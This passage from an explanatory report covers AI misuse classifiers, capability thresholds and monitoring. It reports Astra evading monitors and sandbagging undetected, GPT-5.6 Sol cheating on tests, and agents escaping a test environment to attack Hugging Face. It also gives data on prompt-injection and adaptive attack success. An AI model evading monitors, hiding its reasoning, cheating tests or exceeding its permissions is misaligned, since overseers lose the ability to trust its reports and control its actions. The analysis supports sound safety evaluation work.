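| A cheap, oversensitive classifier, then an expensive one | 5.5 million | 950 | about 5,500 | 15% |

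Adding a stricter second classifier removes 99 percent of the false alerts but causes the system to miss about 50 more harmful conversations, because the second classifier can dismiss correct flags but not recover harmful conversations the first one missed. Making the first classifier oversensitive avoids this loss, and the second classifier, which needs more compute, reads about a twentieth of the traffic.

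Both calculations assume that the second classifier doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both flag any mention of a toxin, both will wrongly flag a toxicologist's question about one. The developer also doesn't know how many harmful conversations there are, since it mostly sees the ones it catches. It can measure how often the system flags traffic, but can only estimate how often it misses an attack.

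### The cheaper version of 2026

Anthropic's researchers later built a system like the one in the last row. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with two weaknesses in the older classifiers. Attackers could split a request into pieces scattered through harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. A classifier that reads the question and answer together can spot both attacks more easily, but it cost 50 percent more to run than the older pair of classifiers.

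To save compute, the researchers run a *linear probe* first. As a model produces each token, it computes many internal numbers called *activations*. A probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate how harmful the exchange is. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In one example in the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

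The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system decides on a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which is what a second stage needs. They compared four designs:

| Design | Compute cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts | Real traffic refused |
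|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large. If the older system used about as much compute as the one in the 2025 paper, the new one would add less than 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model. The improvement in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues suggest when they compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, because by their own measurements the older system had already come down to 0.073 percent. The 0.05 percent is a flag rate from a month of trial use on real traffic. Some of the flagged conversations may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate could be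 lower.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about two at the other two-stage design's rate and about four at the older system's rate, but differences this small could easily be luck. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the new system or the other two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did find some for the latter, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

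The developer also has to train and test a new probe for each model, because a probe reads the activations of one particular model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this case), and the same activation values can mean something different in the next one. A separate classifier reads text, so the developer can place it in front of a new model without retraining it.

### Alerts that people have to judge

Software can block a chat answer on its own because little is at stake. Stopping an agent in the middle of a long task, or a training run that has cost millions of dollars, is a bigger decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for such cases, which looks for models that exceed their permissions during training and internal use.

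OpenAI's monitoring system starts with classifiers that read a model's activations at every token. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

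This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which matters when most alerts are false and staff would prefer not to interrupt expensive work. It also requires someone to be available at all hours. An agent that can run commands can do a lot in half an hour, so the monitor can limit damage but may not prevent it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the runs being monitored, similar to the overhead of Anthropic's first usable classifiers. The company had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It left out some training and other runs in which models used tools, so even a monitor that performed well in tests couldn't have raised an alarm about them. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools, for models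 at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How a capability threshold triggers safeguards

Strong safeguards use compute and annoy users, so developers don't apply them to every model. Many have published policies that name capability thresholds and the protections required at each. At least 12 companies had such policies by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report.

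OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

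For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It immediately extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and paused work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. Anthropic had acted on similar grounds in 2025, when it prepared ASL-3 safeguards for models that might need them. Acting before there is proof makes sense because a developer that waited could be running a dangerous model without protection while it collected evidence.

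According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In trials with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and began releasing it two days later.

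The designation changed who could use the model and for what. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI also warned ordinary users that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops instead, so a deployer whose product uses that interface has to plan for interruptions.

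OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI therefore relies on several layers of safeguards, including classifiers and later detection of misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe layering safeguards as standard practice, and add that fast model development makes it hard to collect evidence on how well safeguards work in realistic conditions.

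A threshold only works if somebody applies it honestly. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Terms such as "many", "hardened" and "sufficiently minimize" leave room for judgement. The company was cautious in August, when it tightened controls based on a suspicion. An outsider would need a safety case, meaning the argument and evidence behind the September decision, to judge whether it was equally cautious about the release.

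### The pause pledge in Anthropic's policy

A developer also has to decide what to do if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development in that case. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

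The condition about a lead reflects a familiar argument about racing. If one of several equally advanced companies pauses, the others, which may be less careful, will still release equally capable models, and the company that paused will lose revenue and influence. On this view, pausing alone makes sense only for a company far enough ahead to give up some of its lead to work on safety.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The argument against the change is that the old pledge was useful because it didn't depend on competitors. It gave the company's safety staff a deadline that commercial staff couldn't move and outsiders a promise they could check. The new condition will rarely apply when several companies are closely matched, which is when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest. Anthropic also judges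 for itself how large its lead is.

Anthropic's review of the policy partly supports both sides. Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible, so a commitment made before anyone knew how to meet it had led to working classifiers. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. But if the policy did influence competitors, they may also copy its later, weaker commitments.

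Transformer's headline was premature. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It acted after a serious incident and with evidence that a Critical model was on the way. So a company may still pause when the danger is visible and recent. The old pledge was meant for the harder case, when a test result is worrying but nothing has gone wrong yet.

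### Monitoring what a model writes while it reasons

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call the *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor, usually another model, can read these steps for signs of cheating or sabotage, sometimes before the monitored model has acted. The chain of thought is easy to obtain, and there are few other sources of information about a model's intentions.

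In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this monitorability as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and several nonprofits. Employees of competing developers rarely sign a common position. Gizmodo notes that one of the authors was Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which would test whether the opportunity was fragile a year later.

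OpenAI defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. In earlier research, it found that models that reason for longer are usually easier to monitor. A developer can often replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which is as capable and easier to monitor but takes more compute to run. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax", which a developer can choose to accept, as it can the cost of a classifier.

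The developer can also destroy monitorability by accident. In reinforcement learning, automated graders score a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a grader sees the reasoning and gives a low score whenever the model writes about cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop writing about it, since either change raises the score. OpenAI therefore has a rule against showing graders the reasoning during training.

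Developers have repeatedly and unknowingly broken the simple rule that graders should not see a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI built a tool to detect this exposure, ran it on past training and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5 percent of training attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake with about 8 percent of the reasoning in training for three models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that Opus 4.6 had already been affected by a separate error of this kind, and Opus 4 by a miscommunication. A written rule was not enough in any of these cases, and OpenAI needed a scanner to find out whether its own rule was being followed.

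OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm, since its measure of monitorability stayed about the same. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader penalizes it only then. That comes to about 15 in every million training attempts (the review has 150, apparently a multiplication error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, which is what researchers most want to see, while its average monitorability score hardly changes. The reviewer put the chance of this kind of outcome at perhaps 3 percent.

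Redwood Research also warned against relying on the rule alone. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, so a model could inherit uninformative reasoning from its predecessor. Training a model to produce clean final answers can also make its reasoning look cleaner, even if no grader reads the reasoning.

### A safeguard that depended on the previous model

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* explains that this means Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of the misbehavior when it misbehaves in tests.

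Astra can also shape its reasoning more deliberately than earlier models could. When OpenAI studied this ability in earlier models, they mostly struggled with it, and the company warned that monitoring would become less reliable if later models improved. According to Forkast, OpenAI's score for this ability rose from 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

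OpenAI offered some reassurance. It said Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers told it to, and it found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

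Fewer flags in that last comparison may not mean better behaviour. If the flags depend partly on reading a model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less would also get fewer. Tests that record actions avoid this problem. In one, testers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. But a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

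Astra thus went on sale with more monitoring of its reasoning than any earlier OpenAI model, although its reasoning was less informative to the monitors. The monitoring still has some use because it also covers actions, and the internal version uses activations too. But the part that reads the reasoning relied on a property that nobody had designed into earlier models or could guarantee in later ones. The safeguard could therefore get worse even if the code, alerts and staff stayed the same.

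A developer can prepare for a drop in monitorability by making monitorability a requirement of the control. The control would specify how monitorability is measured, the lowest acceptable score, and the restrictions that apply if a new model scores below it, such as fewer tools or human approval for risky actions. The developer would then treat a score below the minimum as a failed requirement and could not simply report it in a system card and carry on.

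The problem may grow. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes the model's internal numbers through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors adopting and extending the technique until humans can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had also signed the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Such a standard would have to apply while developers are still choosing a design, because after training they can't easily make a model's reasoning readable if its architecture doesn't require it.

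## Testing whether a control works

A minimum score for monitorability, like any other control, is useful only if its test measures the right thing. Suppose the hotel company tries 300 pages with hidden instructions, and its assistant never sends the invoice. The company has learned that this version of the assistant, with this button and this email tool, resisted those 300 pages, but its customers want to know whether it will resist pages that nobody has written yet.

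The result supports that wider claim only if the 300 pages resemble what real attackers will write, the assistant behaves the same way in use as in the test, the scoring catches every failure, and 300 trials are enough. Researchers have found problems with each of these assumptions.

### What counts as an attempt and as a success

The attack success rate divides successes by attempts, so it depends on how the tester defines a success and an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to take over agents built on 13 models. The participants sent only 67,634 of these attempts to the judges, usually after seeing how the agent had responded, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2 percent across all attempts and 12.8 percent across those sent to the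 judges.

The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still got Opus 4.5 to fail at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, which matters more than its low rate to an attacker who needs only one page that works.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. This was deliberate, because a user who notices an attack can react. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16 percent of the time, nearly twice its official attack success rate. The higher figure is the relevant one for the hotel company, because an invoice sent outside the company is a failure whether or not the assistant mentions it.

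The contest also gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected text, not as a forecast of how often real attacks succeed.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A *static* test uses a fixed set of attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker sees which attempts fail and revises them, as real attackers do. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, so they are good for comparing successive versions of a product.

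In an early government experiment, attacks written for a specific model succeeded far more often than existing ones. In January 2025, staff at what was then the US AI Safety Institute tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used AgentDojo, a public test with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The staff and their colleagues at AISI then wrote new attacks for the model, using some of the office tasks for practice. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on office tasks they had held back. It also worked with the other three sets of tools, so the team had found a weakness in the model rather than a trick that suited a few tasks.

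Later researchers found the same gap in products designed as defences. *MetaSecAlign*, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) raised that rate to 96 percent with an automated search. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences, including MetaSecAlign, with different adaptive attacks. Those attacks succeeded no more than 50 percent of the time against any of the defences that had done best on fixed attacks. An adaptive success rate therefore applies only to the defence and attacker tested, and a stronger attacker may get a very different rate.

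By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on fewer than 1 percent of attacks in static tests, which reused attacks saved from earlier rounds of the contest. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) then had teams of AI agents search for new attacks in 100 simulated tasks. Against the most robust model they tested, the attackers succeeded in 13 percent of the tasks with 150 queries and in 34 percent with their full budget.

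The 34 percent can't be compared with CAISI's 81 percent to measure progress. Kurakin and colleagues counted a task as lost if any of many attack attempts worked. They also switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and gave the attackers harmless goals, such as recording a health reading while the user was booking a tutor. They chose such goals to test whether a model sticks to its user's task, because a model that has started to follow an attacker may still refuse if it recognises a theft. A product could do much better with its outer protections in place, or worse against attackers with larger budgets.

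An adaptive test can also fail to produce any evidence. *RAISED* (2026) ran an automated attacker against its own defence and several others. In most set-ups the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claims protection only against static attacks. A company that reports that its product passed an adaptive test should therefore show that the same attacker can break an unprotected version.

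The choice of fixed attacks matters too. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the others 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. A company can therefore easily get a reassuring result by collecting its attacks from weak models. Gray Swan, which runs the contest, now repeats it every few months. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it held five rounds between January and August 2026.

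### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians set this probability to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

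*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 1 percent. A system that fails once in a hundred uses would still pass such a test about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If people use the product 10 million times, a 1 percent failure rate means 100,000 failures.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
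|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The bound is not an estimate. The true failure rate may be zero, but the test can't establish that.

One published result fits the fourth row. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models behind nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The 0.02 percent bound for that many attacks doesn't apply here, because it assumes the attacks are independent and this attacker built new attempts from the results of old ones.

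Engineers can check this kind of control by reading its code as well as by counting trials. They can work out from the filter's code which replies it blocks, which nobody can do from the learned numbers inside a model. They can check the hotel company's confirmation button in the same way, so its testers can spend less time repeatedly trying to send email and more time looking for routes that avoid the button, such as the web-address trick.

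### Why real use breaks the 3/n rule

Testers often produce trials that are nearly copies of one another. If the company's 300 pages come from 30 templates with ten variations each, and the variations of a template succeed or fail together, the company has effectively run 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 10 percent instead of 1 percent, or up to a million failures in 10 million uses.

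Real attackers create the opposite problem, because they copy what works. In the contest, one participant submitted 63 almost identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The hotel company might see no failures for months and then thousands in a weekend, after somebody posts a working page on a forum. The 3/n bound applies to uses drawn at random from the same mixture as the test, and can't predict when the mixture will change.

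Attackers can also try again. CAISI tested attacks that tried to make the agent perform five tasks, and they succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When CAISI attempted each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 percent. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on every task. The smaller rise suggests that the agent was far more resistant on some tasks than on others. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, so CAISI recommends reporting their results separately. An average could hide that the most damaging attack is also one of the easiest, as was true of the malicious program.

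Scripted test questions also differ from what ordinary users ask. UK AISI compared how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI with machine-generated questions meant to do the same. The people's questions were far more varied, and on dating sites people often avoided asking directly so as not to offend a real match. A model could answer every scripted question correctly and still mislead someone who asks indirectly.

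### When the model recognises the user

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published evidence that a model's response can depend on who makes the request, although testers usually assume that it doesn't. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues asked Claude models the same questions under 280 user identities. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives the model the logged-in user's email address, and added a short memory file with the user's name and job.

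The identities came in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented ordinary Americans. For each identity, the models answered about 100 questions in each of four tasks. They predicted whether they would stick to their own choice in an ethical dilemma, estimated their chance of solving a hard problem, graded another answer, and responded to requests that might be harmful. The researchers compared each identity's average with the average for the ordinary Americans.

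With well-known people in AI, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident about sticking to their choices and 1.5 points less confident about solving problems, and they gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average effects are small, but some names had much larger ones. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points. The model treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than an ordinary user's, and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. It treated borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious 14 points more often than an ordinary user's. The researchers stress that none of this reflects on the people themselves, and nobody is likely to have trained the models to do it.

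Zhong and colleagues used Askell's name to repeat two of the tasks on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in the dilemmas for 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

The study doesn't show that models behave dangerously towards particular people. Rates of outright refusal hardly changed on average, and the researchers mostly measured short answers and the models' statements about themselves, not their conduct in long tasks. They also chose tasks and Claude models that had shown an effect in a small pilot and dropped others, including a task with fairly objective questions about cheating, so effects on an average task are probably smaller. The names that matter also vary between models, so a tester can't correct for the effect with a fixed list. On GLM-5.2, for example, Askell ranked only 45th of the 280 identities.

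Even so, a few points can change the result when a score is close to the pass mark. Testers may not see what customers see if they log in with a work email from a well-known safety institute or fill their scenarios with invented companies. The simplest precaution is to run part of the test through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results.

### What evaluation awareness does to a pass mark

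Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters if the model then behaves differently. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2 percent of real tasks. It recognises 80 percent of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The test will then show a failure rate of

0.20 × 2 percent = 0.4 percent.

If the company accepts failure rates of up to 1 percent, the agent passes, although its real failure rate is 2 percent. Running more trials doesn't help, because it only makes the 0.4 percent estimate more precise. To correct the result, the company would need to know how often the agent recognised that it was being tested and whether that changed its behaviour.

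An obvious way to check whether a model has detected a test is to read its reasoning, but the reasoning of recent models rarely mentions being tested. In Zhong and colleagues' main experiment, a second model searched the reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness and found them in 1.5 percent of 14,066 trials. In their runs with Askell's name, the older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 7.7 percent of cases and the user's identity in 30 percent. For the latest GPT and Claude models, both figures were below 3 percent, yet the user's identity still affected their answers. A model may therefore respond to a clue without mentioning it, so a transcript with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model didn't detect one.

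Testers sometimes give a model clues that it is being tested. Many safety tests insert text into a conversation as if the model had written it, for example to see whether it will continue a harmful plan. A model that can tell this text from its own might treat the whole conversation as staged. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, investigates whether frontier models can tell the difference. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has urged NIST to speed up work on methods for dealing with evaluation awareness.

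Until such methods exist, a developer can compare test results with records of real use. If monitors find violations in 2 percent of real tasks and testers find them in 0.4 percent of artificial ones, the tests are probably too easy to recognise or too unlike real work. The comparison depends on the monitors catching violations in real use, which is also uncertain.

### One model, three time horizons

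Even when a tester has recorded exactly what a model did, the result can depend on how the tester scores it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of work by a skilled person, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

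| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it may underrate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the required output by any means, which somebody worried about sabotage might want to know. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so that choice isn't neutral. Long tasks were already scarce, as only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6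 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still had to give an opinion on whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It concluded that the model had not, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests mostly on evidence from outside METR's own test.

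METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. A developer that wants to set a pass mark on such a test should therefore write down the instructions and the scoring rule before it sees any results, so that it can't choose between 11 hours and 270 hours afterwards.

### Test sets with wrong answers

The test questions can also be faulty. *SWE-bench Verified* was for some time a standard measure of programming ability, and OpenAI used such scores to track capabilities for its Preparedness Framework. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and the answer counts as correct if it passes hidden software tests. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem for the collection.

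In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4 percent). The most common fault was that the hidden tests were too narrow. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name failed.

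A model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6 percent on the whole set. The best published score was 80.9 percent, which left little room for legitimate improvement. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which means the models had seen them in training. One of its own models solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without such knowledge. Nobody could say how much the faulty tests had lowered scores or how much the leaked answers had raised them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

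OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the test's tasks are broken too.

Tests of safety controls can have the same faults, but with different consequences. In a programming test, a grader that rejects good answers makes a model look worse than it is. In a test of a safeguard, the dangerous fault is a grader that accepts a bad answer, for example by counting a reply as a refusal because it begins with an apology, even though it then gives the requested instructions. OpenAI's first audit would have missed most such faults because it covered only problems that the model often failed. In the second audit, human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks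 was that the tests let incomplete work pass, while an AI-assisted review found this fault in 4.1 percent. Auditors of safety tests should therefore check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

A published list of attacks can leak into a developer's training data, and the model may then learn to refuse those attacks but stay vulnerable to others. This is one reason to keep some attacks private. Gray Swan publishes the software for its contest but only a small share of the attacks, and the published ones all target models that anyone can download.

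### Proposals for better evidence

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of practice for safety claims. It starts from the premise that safety research has to show what a system can't be made to do, whereas most AI research shows what it can do. High average scores are poor evidence for this because the rare failures are what matter.

The code has eight principles. Researchers should register their hypotheses in advance, publish failures as well as successes, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. For any major safety claim, they should commission at least one independent team to try to prove it wrong. They should also keep a list of what they don't know, with numbers where possible. Reviewers score each principle as absent, partly met or met, and choose the lower score when in doubt. If researchers withhold something, such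 as a working attack, they have to say what it is, why they withheld it, and who can access it.

Navaie tried a simpler set of criteria on ten published papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers in the sample, the share of papers across the field that cite such a check could be as high as 27.8 percent. Navaie was the only person to score the papers and calls the result indicative, so by the code's standards it still needs an independent check.

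The main objection to the code is that a hostile replication can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Navaie answers in part by asking for more evidence only where a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. He cites commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this from flights alone would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. Aviation engineers instead combine tests with an argument about the design, and makers of AI controls will have to do the same wherever they need very low failure rates.

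Much of the code takes little effort to follow, and a deployer can apply it to a single control. The hotel company might replace "protected against prompt injection" with this statement: "Two testers spent 40 hours attacking version 14 through ordinary customer accounts and could see all its replies. They tried 120 unrelated attacks, and the assistant sent no invoice without the user's approval. The same attacks obtained 45 invoices from a version without the approval button." A customer can work out that the upper bound on the success rate for attacks of this kind is about 2.5 percent, and can ask what would happen if the testers had 400 hours.

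### Faults that imperfect tests still find

Testing is worth the expense even though a clean result supports little, because a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. A single confirmed failure proves that the failure can happen, even if the trials weren't independent and the model recognised most of them as tests.

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, didn't produce a usable time horizon, but it showed that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. A company that lets such a model write and check its own software needs to know this, whatever the time horizon is. Because the cheating was easy to see and OpenAI had found and shared similar incidents, METR thought that more serious misbehaviour would probably be noticed too. That inference is weaker, since people who catch obvious cheating may still miss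 cheating that is carefully hidden. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Checking this would take deeper access to a developer's systems than outside testers usually get before a release.

Imperfect tests can also help a deployer choose between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports cases in which models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier than leading US models to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the contest's successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. These percentages don't predict how often a real product will fail, but they give a deployer choosing between the two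 Gemini models a good reason to prefer the newer one. The deployer could also use the attacks that worked as the first cases in its own test.

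## How the July 2026 agent incident changed rules for training and testing

Some controls start with an incident rather than a research paper. A system does damage, investigators work out why, and the company or the government writes rules to prevent a repeat. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Three months later, OpenAI had changed how it trains and tests models, and three US agencies had published guidance for the industry.

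### The break-in

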